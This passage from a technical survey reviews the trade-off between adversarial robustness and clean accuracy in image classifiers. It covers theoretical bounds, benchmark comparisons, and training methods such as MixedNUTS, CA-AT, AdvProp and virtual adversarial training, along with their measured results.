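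Suppose that a function with p adjustable parameters fits n training examples with d input values each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their theorem implies that

$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels somehow, but a smooth fit needs about nd, which is d times as many. The theorem requires three conditions:

- The labels contain random noise, and the function fits the training data more closely than anyone could who knew the true rule but not the noise.
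- The inputs come from a distribution on which every smooth function is nearly constant for most inputs. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property, known as isoperimetry, and so do mixtures of a moderate number of them.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

The proof compares the chance that one function fits the noise with the number of functions in the family. On isoperimetric data, a function with Lipschitz constant L hardly varies from one typical input to the next, so the probability that it matches n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For at least one function to fit, p must be about nd/L² or more, and rearranging gives the bound.

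For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The robust networks of Debenedetti and colleagues had between 36 million and 266 million weights, so the bound on their Lipschitz constants is about 0.8 to 2 times an unknown constant. The bound therefore doesn't show that the networks were too small. Photographs also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, which lowers the effective d, and most CIFAR-10 labels are correct, so the condition about noise may not hold. Even if the law applies, it gives only a necessary condition for fitting the training data smoothly, and a network that meets it can still fail on new pictures.

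Experiments suggest that model size is not the main limit at present. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports that networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even with guarantees against L2 changes of size 1, but perform much worse on the test set. These networks have enough capacity to fit 50,000 images, though they might not have enough for a much larger training set.

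Larger networks help somewhat even without extra data. Rice and colleagues trained networks of increasing width. Every network overfitted, which is often a sign that a model is too flexible, but wider networks generally had higher robust accuracy on the test set, both at its peak and at the end of training. The researchers conclude that training for longer and adding weights have separate effects, although both make a model more complex.

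Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good generated images, the best way to use extra computation is to increase the number of weights and images at about the same rate. By that standard, an earlier record network with 267 million weights was too large for its data. Using the same amount of computation, they trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

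## How much accuracy do robust models give up today?

Larger networks and more data have made robust networks more accurate, but nearly all still do worse on clean images than ordinary networks. On the standard benchmarks, they are on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same architecture. New training methods typically recover only a point or two of that gap.

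### Comparing robust models with ordinary ones

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models from four RobustBench leaderboards with that of several ordinary models. Most of the ordinary models' figures come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. One comparison uses the best ordinary model on the site, and another the median. A third uses an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a related architecture if no figure has been published for the same one. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

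| Benchmark and attacker's limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best | Loss against median | Loss against matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

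For a company that doesn't expect attacks, the relevant comparison is between a robust model and the best ordinary model, which it could use instead. But the best ordinary model may also have a better architecture, or may have been trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. Comparing models with the same architecture removes the first advantage and comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduces the average accuracy gap from 12.0 points to 7.6.

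The median is harder to interpret because it depends on which results people published. Ordinary ImageNet models on the site range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the CIFAR leaderboards have only about 20 entries each. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model of its time, but this hardly changed the results. The best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already 99.4% in 2019.

All these averages include old and weak models, one of which classifies only 44.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The most robust model in each category does considerably better than average.

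| Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 93.6% | 75.3% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 21.0 |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 12.2 |

All four use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training. The accuracy loss has also shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2020 were on average 30 percentage points less accurate than that year's best ordinary model, compared with 14 points for those from 2024.

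### How good are the matches?

Bunzel found a matching architecture for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of them were matched to a related network rather than the same one. With only the exact matches, the average accuracy loss is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, 4.0 for CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. Only the CIFAR-100 figure differs much from the average over all matches.

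The original CIFAR-100 figure probably contains a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 (depth 70, width 16), 20.21 points below its reference, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is exactly the accuracy of a related network, WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the benchmark reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and against that figure the loss would be 5.6 points. If other CIFAR-100 models have the same wrong reference, the average of 17.5 points is too high. The 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, although it rests on only ten models.

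Other choices make the loss look too small. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel again compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34%. WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%, and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 would probably do at least as well with ordinary training. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original published weights of each ordinary network, although newer weights from an improved training recipe exist. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity limit also trained on extra data, which would have helped an ordinary network too.

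Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched references, one on CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit (by 0.40 points) and one on ImageNet (by 0.39). The most robust L2 model also beats its reference, by 0.17 points. But both CIFAR-10 results come from comparisons with a related architecture, and no L2 model beats a reference with exactly the same architecture. The ImageNet model is the only remaining case, and its advantage might disappear against a better-trained ordinary network.

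RobustBench's other weakness is its age, since Bunzel reports that its newest model dates from 2024. In the more recent *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) measured the same network before and after adversarial training, so they didn't need to find a matching network for comparison. They used ViT-B, an image transformer with 85 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet.

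| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Loss | Robust accuracy after (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% | 11.2 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 64.1% | 22.0 | 22.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.9% | 58.8% | 22.1 | 14.9% |

These losses are larger than Bunzel's averages for exact matches. They come from plain adversarial training, without the very large sets of generated images used to get the best results on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy is also far below the record. A developer who follows the basic recipe should therefore expect to lose more accuracy than the leaderboard suggests.

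The same researchers tried to limit the loss of accuracy by changing only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 41.2% to 41.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 82.6%. On CIFAR-100, both accuracies fell. The method's main benefit is lower memory use during training, and the researchers acknowledge that the trade-off remains.

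### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

A developer can also leave both networks as they are and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the probabilities that the two networks give to each label:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Under attack, the ordinary network often assigns a wrong label a probability close to 1. MixedNUTS therefore discards that network's probabilities and assigns its top label a probability of 1. The robust network can then override that label only if the probability of its own top label exceeds that of any other label by more than (1 − α)/α.

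Suppose α = 0.8, so the required lead is 0.25. On a clean picture of a dog, the robust network wrongly favours "cat", giving it 0.45 and "dog" 0.40, while the ordinary network correctly answers "dog". The mixture gives "dog" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52 and "cat" 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake. Suppose an attacker then changes another picture of a dog so that the ordinary network answers "cat", while the robust network gives "dog" 0.70 and "cat" 0.20. The mixture gives "dog" 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 and "cat" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.36, so the attack fails.

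This works because robust networks tend to be more confident in their correct answers, even under attack, than in their mistakes on clean pictures. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in a range of published models. MixedNUTS increases this difference in confidence by rescaling the robust network's output scores, pushing the small ones towards zero and raising the results to a power. A search over a few hundred settings selects those that let the ordinary network correct the most mistakes, while the robust network's answer still prevails on about 98.5% or 99% of the attacked pictures it gets right. Neither network needs further training.

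The table compares the mixture with its robust network alone. Some of the robust network's figures are calculated from the reported changes in error.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, robust network | Clean accuracy, mixture | Robust accuracy, robust network | Robust accuracy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 95.2% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 83.1% | 42.7% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% | 81.5% | 59.6% | 58.5% |

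Bai and colleagues had to adapt AutoAttack to target the whole mixture because the ordinary network's all-or-nothing output provides no useful gradient for a standard attack.

Robust accuracy falls on all three datasets, so MixedNUTS doesn't remove the trade-off. But the loss is unusually small relative to the gain in clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy falls by 0.9 points and clean accuracy rises by 7.9. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the mixture also achieved better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than networks trained with TRADES, which balances clean loss against stability under attack. A larger TRADES network, about the size of the mixture, did no better than the original TRADES network.

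Some of the gain comes from the ordinary networks, which were trained on extra data. The mixture also runs both networks on every image, which takes at least 25% more computation than running the robust one alone.

### Changing the training method

Other researchers have tried to make a single network both more accurate and more robust. Many test their ideas on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. According to Bunzel, an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 93.0% clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training with PGD lowers clean accuracy by 10.1 points, to 82.9%, and gives 46.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

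| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| Conflict-aware training (CA-AT) | 86.6% | 35.2% |
| Smoother change of scores (RPAT) | 83.2% | 48.0% |
| Robust Alignment (RAAT) | 83.7% | 47.9% |

Many training methods minimise a weighted sum of the clean loss and the loss under attack. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this works badly when the gradients of the two losses point in different directions. They prove that, when the attacker is limited to small changes to the input, their measure of this conflict is at most proportional to the square of that limit.

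Xue and colleagues' method, CA-AT, compares the directions of the two gradients at each step. If the cosine between them is above a threshold γ, it uses only the clean gradient. Otherwise, it adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to raise the cosine between their sum and the clean gradient to γ. For example, if the clean gradient is (1, 0), the adversarial gradient is (0, 1) and γ = 0.8, CA-AT uses (1.33, 1), which leans towards the clean gradient, whereas a simple average would weight both equally. Xue and colleagues say that this keeps training from stalling when the two gradients are equal and opposite, but their formula also gives zero in that case.

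A ResNet-18 trained with γ = 0.8 had 74.4% robust accuracy under PGD but 35.2% under AutoAttack. Training on an equal mix of the two losses gave 47.0% under PGD. Raising γ to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.1% and reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.7%.

The 39-point drop between the two attacks suggests that PGD failed to find harmful changes that existed. Accuracy under PGD fell only to 70.3% when the attacker's limit was quadrupled to 32/255, which supports this explanation. Xue and colleagues try to rule it out with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and CA-AT did better than the alternatives there too. But an ordinary network also kept 70.3% accuracy in that test, when a strong attack would have reduced it to about zero, so the test was too weak to settle the matter.

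Under AutoAttack, CA-AT makes a poor trade of robustness for clean accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a TRADES network with β = 1 had 87.0% clean accuracy and 44.7% robust accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack typically lowers the robust accuracy of such networks by only a few points, so the TRADES network would still be above CA-AT's 35.2%.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that the output scores of an adversarially trained network unexpectedly changed less on pictures where the attack succeeded than on pictures where it failed. They conclude that training puts so much weight on keeping the scores constant on difficult pictures that it fails to move the decision boundary away from them.

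A simpler explanation for the measurement is that difficult pictures probably start closer to the decision boundary, where a small change in the scores can change the model's answer. The measurement therefore doesn't show that training too hard on these pictures causes the loss of accuracy, although the resulting method may still help.

The RPAT method encourages the scores to change at a steady rate between the clean picture and the attacked one. It computes the scores for both pictures and for the picture halfway between them, and penalises any difference between the change over the first half and the change over the second. There is no penalty if the score for the correct label goes from 4 to 3 to 2, but there is a large one if it goes from 4 to 3.9 to 2, even though the total change is the same.

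Wang and Liu added this penalty to four existing training methods and tested each on three datasets under two threat models. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy both rose in 20 of the 24 cases. In each of the other four, one of the two fell. The largest drop was in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 77.9% to 75.4%, with MART, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

The method in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats pictures near the decision boundary differently from other pictures. These are pictures that the network classifies correctly, but that an attack of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make it misclassify. Weakening the attacks on these pictures during training had almost no effect on the network's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other pictures sharply reduced robustness.

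RAAT uses weaker attacks on pictures near the decision boundary. It also makes two versions of each picture, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked versions and trains the network so that its output for the blend matches its outputs for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions.

RAAT improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For the larger WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points, while clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet but hardly changed on the other two datasets. RAAT's advantage over stronger methods is less certain. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.2 points higher than those of an earlier method that also compares two versions of each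 picture, but repeated runs varied by about as much.

In most tests, RPAT and RAAT raise both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they recover only 0.3 and 0.8 of the 10.1 points of lost clean accuracy. Switching to WideResNet-28-10 with plain adversarial training helps much more, raising clean accuracy from 82.9% to 87.5% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 51.0%. Clean accuracy is still 8.5 points below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, because the ordinary version also improves on ResNet-18.

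Networks trained with different methods also tend to fail on the same images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, attacked four ResNet-18 networks, each trained with a different method. For more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. This may be why new training objectives have brought such small gains when the network and the data stay the same.

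### The cost in vision-language models

Vision-language models, such as the widely used CLIP, learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, so it can recognise classes for which it has had no labelled examples. This is called zero-shot classification. Adversarial training can weaken this ability as well as reduce accuracy on the task the developer trains the model for.

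Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuned a version of CLIP on ImageNet with several methods. Zero-shot accuracy was 38.8% after adversarial training with TeCoA and 60.4% after WiSE-FT, a non-adversarial method that keeps the weights close to their original values. On pictures from sources unlike the training data, TeCoA averaged 38.0%, compared with 57.4% for CLIP before fine-tuning. But WiSE-FT gave no protection against a PGD attack with a limit of 4/255, which reduced its accuracy to zero.

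Part of the difference of almost 22 points between the two methods comes from moving the weights too far, which lowers accuracy whether or not the training pictures contain attacks. Chopra and colleagues measured how far each method moved the weights relative to their original size, and found 0.47 for TeCoA, 0.38 for ordinary training and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. They report that zero-shot accuracy fell by more than 15% for every method above 0.30, including ordinary training.

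Their own method, GRACE, leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices alongside them. It also keeps the model's internal representations of a clean picture and its attacked version close together, and makes the model less sensitive to changes in its weights. Its accuracy averaged 57.0% on pictures from unfamiliar sources, almost as high as the original CLIP's, and was 22.4% under attack. This suggests that a vision-language model can gain some robustness without losing much of its general ability. But the 22.4% was measured with PGD, and CA-AT's results show that a stronger attack can lower such a figure substantially.

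These measurements are of little use for estimating how much ordinary performance text-only language models lose when trained to resist attacks. Attackers usually change words in text, so a limit on pixel changes such as 4/255 has no direct equivalent. Ordinary performance also covers many tasks, from answering questions to writing code, and training against attacks could affect each differently.

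## When does training on adversarial examples raise accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but some methods use adversarial examples to raise it. They tend to help when networks are very large, when labels are scarce, or when the test data differ from the training data. Most of the resulting networks that researchers have tested with strong attacks had little or no robustness, so these gains don't show that robustness and accuracy rise together. In these cases the adversarial examples act as a regulariser, discouraging the network from fitting accidental details of its training data.

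### Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial pictures

The best-known gain on a large dataset comes from AdvProp (adversarial propagation), which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. It relies on changing batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks.

Each layer of a network turns a picture into many numbers, called activations. Batch normalisation keeps an activation h on a stable scale by computing

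$$\hat{h} = a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + b,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the current batch of pictures, and a and b are parameters that the network learns. At test time, the network replaces μ and σ with running averages from training.

Mixing two kinds of pictures in a batch can distort these statistics. Suppose an activation has mean 1 on clean pictures and mean 3 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of both has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.41. With a = 1 and b = 0, the normalised activation then averages −0.71 on clean pictures instead of 0, and 0.71 on adversarial ones. Xie and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was why earlier attempts to train on both kinds of pictures had lowered clean accuracy.

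AdvProp therefore gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch-normalisation layers. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures and attack the network with PGD, using the auxiliary layers.
2. Pass the clean pictures through the network with the main normalisation layers.
3. Pass the adversarial pictures through the same network with the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and adjust the weights to lower the sum.

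All other layers process both kinds of pictures. After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers, so the final network is the same size as an ordinary one.

The table gives results for EfficientNet-B7, a large image network. "Joint training" uses the same clean and adversarial pictures but only one set of normalisation layers. ImageNet-C contains pictures with noise, blur and similar damage. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are unusually hard to classify, and Stylized-ImageNet contains pictures with their textures replaced but their shapes kept.

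| Test | Ordinary training | Joint training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

AdvProp raises accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points, and joint training without separate layers achieves nearly all of that gain. The separate layers make more difference on the altered and unusual pictures, and in smaller or older networks. On four ResNets, joint training lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

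Larger networks benefit more from AdvProp, which added at most 0.4 points to the accuracy of EfficientNets smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points for those larger than B4. The best attack strength also depends on network size. Raising the attack limit from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered the accuracy of B0, the smallest network, from 77.6% to 77.1%, but raised that of B7 from 85.0% to 85.2%. Both limits are much weaker than the 16/255 used in earlier studies that found a loss of accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that weaker attacks keep the adversarial images closer to the clean ones, and that larger networks handle the remaining difference better.

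Training on adversarial pictures alone still did harm. It reduced the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%.

In these respects AdvProp behaves like data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. With only basic processing such as cropping, B7 reached 84.0% accuracy. AutoAugment, a standard set of rotations, colour changes and other alterations, added 0.5 points. AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2.

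### Is the network that AdvProp keeps robust?

Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on clean, damaged and unusual pictures, but not under adversarial attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested networks with the same two-branch design under attack in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255, and varied which parts of batch normalisation the clean and adversarial pictures shared.

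| Normalisation | Layers used at test time | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | The only set | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Everything separate | Adversarial | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Everything separate | Clean | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Only a and b separate | Clean | 94.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Only μ and σ separate | Clean | 89.2% | 49.5% | 43.0% |

AdvProp keeps the clean layers, and with them the network has almost no robustness. Replacing them with the adversarial layers lets the same weights withstand 46.2% of attacks but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. A developer can therefore choose an accurate network or a robust one after training, but can't have both at once.

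The last row supports this reading. When clean and adversarial pictures share a and b, the clean branch becomes fairly robust, and its accuracy falls by almost six points. Clean accuracy was highest when the clean branch did not have to be robust.

Joint training may be a better candidate for a real exception, because EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.6 points from it with no second branch to discard, but the joint B7 would need a strong test to show that it is robust. In the first row, a jointly trained network with 49.8% accuracy under PGD kept only 7.0% under AutoAttack. That result doesn't settle whether the joint B7 is robust, since the gap could be different for a much larger network trained against weaker attacks.

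These experiments also cast doubt on the original explanation of why separate layers help. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, had argued that clean and adversarial pictures come from two different domains and need separate statistics. A ResNet-152 with separate layers gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet through the clean branch. Its adversarial branch withstood 38.3% of attacks with a limit of 16/255, compared with 20.9% for a network with shared layers. (The attacks tried to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder for the attacker than producing any wrong label.)

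However, separating only a and b works about as well as separating everything. Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial changes shift the statistics no more than random noise of the same size. They propose that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs some separate parameters for each. That explanation fits the table better than the one based on domains.

### What the gain costs

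An attack with K steps needs K passes through the network for each picture. Training on the clean picture and on its altered copy takes two more, so AdvProp with five steps costs seven times as much as ordinary training. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, tested how much of the gain remains at a lower cost. Their results for ResNet-50 are:

| Training | Relative cost | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error score |
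|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, fewer passes through the data | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack, fewer passes through the data | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4 |

The one-step attack gave higher clean accuracy than the five-step attack, so the method's benefit evidently doesn't come from finding the worst change to an input. Simply shortening the training to match the compute of ordinary training made the results much worse.

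Fast AdvProp attacks only 20% of the images, uses a single attack step, and reuses the gradients from the attack to update the weights. With the same amount of computation as ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 but not at all on ResNet-101. Attacking half the images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 75.4%, partly because the extra computation left time for fewer passes through the data. So when computation is fixed, adversarial examples improve clean accuracy very little, though they still help on corrupted images.

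### Learning from a few labels

Virtual adversarial training achieves larger gains by using pictures without labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, add a penalty to the ordinary loss for each picture x, labelled or not:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x),\, p(x+r)\big).$$

Here p(x) is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the labels for input x, and D measures how much two such sets differ. The attack is "virtual" because it is designed to change the network's current prediction, regardless of the true label.

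The gradient of D is zero at the clean picture, as with the TRADES penalty, so it can't be used there to find the worst r. For a small r, D is about ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D with respect to r, so the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. The method approximates this eigenvector by taking a tiny step in a random direction, computing the gradient there and using the gradient's direction for r. One such round was enough in practice.

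Random noise is a much weaker test of smoothness than the worst change of the same length. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so if H had only one eigenvalue above zero, a random change would on average raise D by only 1/784 as much. The table compares test error for the two kinds of change.

| Dataset | Labelled pictures | Error, random changes | Error, virtual adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
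| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |

On MNIST, the advantage of adversarial changes over random ones was more than five percentage points with 100 labels but only 0.2 with all 60,000. With all the labels and neither penalty, the error was 1.11% on MNIST and 6.67% on CIFAR-10.

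Unlabelled pictures help because pictures of the same class tend to form clusters. If a decision boundary runs through a cluster, small changes to nearby pictures alter the network's answers, which training penalises heavily. Training therefore pushes the boundary into the empty space between clusters, and a few labels are then enough to identify each cluster's class. Miyato and colleagues illustrate this with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones in a plane.

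These networks may have some robustness, since the penalty directly rewards stable answers. *Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks For Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) reports that virtual adversarial training withstood L-infinity attacks better than several related methods. But that comparison came three years before AutoAttack, so it doesn't show how the networks would fare against it.

TRADES later used nearly the same penalty to defend networks, with a ten-step attack instead of the single round. On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight on that penalty made networks more robust but less accurate. So a mild version of the penalty can raise accuracy, but a version strong enough to defend the network lowers it.

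### Small changes to word embeddings

A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A training method can change these numbers slightly, which it can't do to the words themselves. FreeLB, which Chen Zhu and co-authors introduced in 2019, takes several gradient steps to find a harmful change to the embeddings. It also collects the gradients for the weights at each step and updates the model with their average, so the attack adds less computation than it otherwise would.

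On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fine-tuning with FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. The stronger RoBERTa-large improved only from 88.5 to 88.8. A related method, SMART, penalises changes in the model's answers much as virtual adversarial training does. Another, VILLA, applies adversarial training to models that combine pictures and text. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists VILLA among the uses of adversarial examples beyond attack and defence.

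A higher GLUE score is weak evidence that a model resists attacks. A slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any actual word, while an attacker who replaces one word with another changes the embedding much more. A separate test with real word substitutions is needed to show whether training on the small changes protects against the large ones.

### Small training sets

Adversarial training can also raise accuracy without unlabelled data or separate layers when there are few training examples. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. On small subsets, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two. As the training sets grew, the gain disappeared, and adversarial training then lowered clean accuracy.

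Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 seem to contradict this, because the drop in accuracy from adversarial training was largest on the smallest subsets. The earlier example with three inputs shows how both results are possible, since the same altered example could raise or lower the clean error, depending on how much the irrelevant input varied. Scarce data leave room for the extra examples to raise or lower accuracy, depending on the task and on the attacks used in training.

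MNIST also provides a rare case in which adversarial training appears to make a network both more accurate and more robust. With the full training set and an L-infinity limit of 0.1, it raised clean accuracy from 99.31% to 99.36% and accuracy under PGD from 29% to 95%. The gain in clean accuracy is five of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance, but there was no measurable loss. With a limit of 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 97.37%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6% even with a limit of 2/255.

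Adversarial training does not always raise accuracy on small datasets. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) adversarially trained ordinary pretrained networks on five modest image datasets, including birds, dogs and cars. It describes low clean accuracy as a wider problem than earlier reports had suggested, and proposes varying the attack limit during training to address it.

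### Recordings unlike the training data

Adversarial examples seem more useful when the test data come from a different source from the training data. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of individual birds and tested them on long field recordings with background noise and overlapping calls. They scored the networks with a form of average precision that runs from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised the mean score over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came on a particularly noisy set. There was almost no gain on the easiest set, where ordinary training already scored 0.68.

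Some of this improvement may come from the method's worst-case changes to the weights rather than from the altered inputs. Such changes can raise clean accuracy on their own, as they do in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

The networks were not robust in any useful sense. Heinrich and colleagues trained them with a limit of 0.1, but under a ten-step PGD attack with half that limit, every network scored below 0.01 on a scale where 1 means that the attack does no damage. At a limit of 0.01, adversarial training raised the better network's score from 0.03 to 0.15. Adversarial training did improve results on field recordings, but protection against an attacker can't explain that gain.

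### Starting a new task from a robust network

Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a smaller dataset, a practice called transfer learning. They can leave the network unchanged and train only a linear classifier on the activations of its second-to-last layer, or they can adjust all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning and takes more compute.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared robust and ordinary starting networks on 12 datasets, using ordinary training for the new tasks. The table shows clean accuracy on five of the datasets.

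| Dataset | Linear classifier, ordinary start | Linear classifier, robust start | Fine-tuning, ordinary start | Fine-tuning, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Starting from a robust model raises accuracy by an average of 5.2 points with a linear classifier and 0.8 points with full fine-tuning over all 12 datasets. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain with a linear classifier and a little under half with full fine-tuning.

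Robust networks transferred better despite being less accurate on ImageNet. For one architecture, robust training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among six equally robust networks, however, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy each help transfer, even though increasing one usually reduces the other.

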